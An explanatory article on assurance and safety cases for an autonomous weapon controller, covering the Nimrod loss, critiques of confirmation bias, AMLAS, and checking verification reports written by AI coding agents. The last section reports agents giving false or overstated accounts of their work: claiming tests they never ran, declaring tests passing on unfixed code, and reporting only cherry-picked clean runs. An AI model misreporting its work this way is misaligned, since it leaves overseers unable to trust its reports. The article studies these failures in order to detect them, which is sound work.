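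**"No incidents to date."** For a weapon that nobody has used, this is true but uninformative. Suppose the developers have also carried out 30 range trials. They could write:

> Nobody has used version 4.2 in a real engagement. It made no unintended engagements in 30 range trials, all in clear weather against a cooperative drone. If the trials were independent and representative of those conditions, the rate of unintended engagements in those conditions is at most 10%, with 95% confidence.

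### The Nimrod safety case

Even a long field record can mislead. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a type of reconnaissance aircraft that had been flying for more than 30 years, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot pipe.

The Nimrod had a safety case, a type of assurance case, finished only the year before the aircraft was lost. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In the executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

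The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the analysis. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft was in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not tell its customer at the handover meetings how many hazards it had left in these groups. The Ministry of Defence's project team later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

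The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for so long. But its design had changed in that time, including the addition of permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, and the air force was using the aircraft more heavily. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave added that none of the crews or engineers at its base had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

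Kelly warned of diagrams that contain the claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and a reference to a log where the details are less reassuring. Developers of the example controller would make a similar mistake if they wrote "verified" in the summary and listed the delay claim as open in an appendix. An open question is safest in the claim itself, where anyone approving the weapon will see it.

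Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", keeping them short and giving operators a major role in writing them. The disaster also led Britain to set up the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator. Its rule on safety cases, *RA1205 Issue 8*, requires a valid argument that an aircraft is "safe to operate and being operated safely within a clearly defined context", which a developer can't provide with design documents alone.

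### Confirmation bias and the replies

Nancy Leveson, who helped run the experiment with 27 student programs, is the best-known critic of safety cases. According to Hawkins, one of her main objections is confirmation bias, in which engineers who set out to show that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and tend to ignore the rest. Goal Structuring Notation, the most common way of drawing a safety case, may encourage this because it puts the desired conclusion in the top box. The software company BlackBerry QNX refers to "some evidence" that the notation leads to confirmation bias.

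Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, take the objection seriously although they work at York, where much of the method originated. They reject another criticism, that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project. In his later paper, Hawkins asks developers to treat each claim as a proposal. Every time they break a claim into smaller ones, they must look for challenges before going further. Independent reviewers then examine the result, and developers update it whenever the system or its use changes.

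*Assurance 2.0* (2020) points out that outside reviewers usually arrive late and only from time to time. It therefore recommends that developers record their own search for defeaters, and it describes a "countercase", an assurance case for the opposite conclusion. For the example weapon, the countercase's writer would try to show that the controller *does* fire after its authorisation expires. The writer would find the slow processor and the drifting clock, and might also ask whether restarting the controller restarts the countdown, a danger missing from the table above. The writer should have no stake in the weapon's approval. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) similarly recommends using both internal and third-party challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws.

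Developers can also manipulate lists of doubts, for example by padding them with easily dismissed objections. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording the severity of each doubt and the reasons for dismissing it. QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case shows that formal independence isn't enough either. Reviewers should list the documents they read and the tests they repeated.

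Researchers know little about whether assurance cases help reviewers find flaws. Habli and colleagues found that the main study of assurance cases' effectiveness relied on interviews and earlier literature, which contained few systematic experiments. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and none is likely to pay for the same work twice to provide a comparison. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) ran an experiment on the narrower question of whether the choice of notation influences the argument's structure. Calculating a level of confidence for the whole case doesn't solve the problem, because the methods NASA (2016) examined can give implausible results.

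A weapons programme could run its own small experiment by removing the evidence for one branch of an assurance case. It could give half the reviewers the case and the other half the same documents without the argument, then count how many in each group notice the gap.

The evidence doesn't justify relying on assurance cases alone, but developers can use them alongside fixed rules. Wilkinson notes in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that regulators often use both. An American developer could complete the tasks in MIL-STD-882E and also write an assurance case to explain what the results show.

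### Claims about learned components

The Department of Defense guidebook recommends Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a 2021 method from the University of York, for systems that contain learned components. AMLAS has six stages, in which developers define the component's role, set its safety requirements, manage the data, train the model, verify it and integrate it into the system. Each stage produces part of the assurance case.

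In the example weapon, developers would start with the danger that the image classifier labels a friendly aircraft "hostile". They might limit this error to at most 1 in 10,000 independent tracks, with separate limits for rain and fog. They would then have to argue that the training data include enough aircraft in those conditions, and have the model tested on images they have never seen. AMLAS structures the argument, but people still have to choose and justify the limit. Evidence about the classifier also can't replace evidence about the radar, the operator or the launcher. York published separate guidance, SACE, for the safety of a whole autonomous system in a complex environment.

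The guidebook doesn't specify which version of AMLAS to use, so a developer who claims to have followed it should name the version and list any unfinished stages.

### Verification reports written by AI agents

AI coding agents write code, test it and report the results, and their reports are often wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the agent's own records. In a separate set of disputed claims, the most common problem was overstated success. One agent reported that its change ensured certain database tables would exist, but its code discarded every instruction for creating them. The user found out by restarting the server and getting the same errors.

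Some agents report checks they did not run on the final program. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output in both development cases, but the finished file differed from every version the model had run. All nine unsupported reports in the analysis claimed that the work was complete, while none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. An agent's admission of failure may therefore deserve more trust than its claim of success.

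A report can mislead even when the tests passed. In an example from *DecepEval* (2026), an agent reported "All tests passing" and declared the system ready for release, although it had not changed the faulty function. The visible tests checked only that the function loaded and could handle an empty input.

Selective reporting is harder to spot. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that agents in a study by Owen ran many nearly identical experiments, submitted the best results, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Suppose an engagement controller commits a violation in 1 of every 1,000 simulated runs. A campaign of 3,000 runs has a 5% chance of finding none. If an agent runs 20 such campaigns with different random numbers, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one clean result. If it reports only a clean campaign, every number in the report could be accurate, but readers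 would draw the wrong conclusion.

Readers need evidence that they can check without trusting the agent.

| Evidence | How a reader can check it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof file | Run the proof checker and read the statement it proves | Whether the statement and assumptions fit the weapon |
| Reproducible run | Repeat it with the same software, simulator, settings and random seeds | Whether the simulator is realistic and the agent reported every run |
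| Log | Compare its hashes and signatures with copies that someone else holds | Anything that happened outside the logged system |

Proof files are the easiest to confirm, while logs need more protection. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a system that hashes and signs an agent's session logs and keeps both the logs and the signing key out of the agent's reach. *Hearsay* (2026) requires that an outsider be able to compare the log with something the logged system did not write, so that system's own signature is not enough.

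Developers can make selective reporting detectable by committing to a list of runs before the agent starts. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) combines such a list with a rule for what evidence each claim needs, so that readers can see when a run is missing. For a simulation campaign, the list could contain all the random seeds, and the test agency could hold a copy.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) examines the claim "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof". Signatures and outside copies can reveal tampering, but they can't show that it is impossible, so "tamper-evident" is the better term. A second record can help check whether the logs are complete, but only for the events it covers.

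If an agent reports that it timed the example weapon's processor under full load, but there is no log or repeatable test, the delay claim remains unsupported and does not count as a pass.
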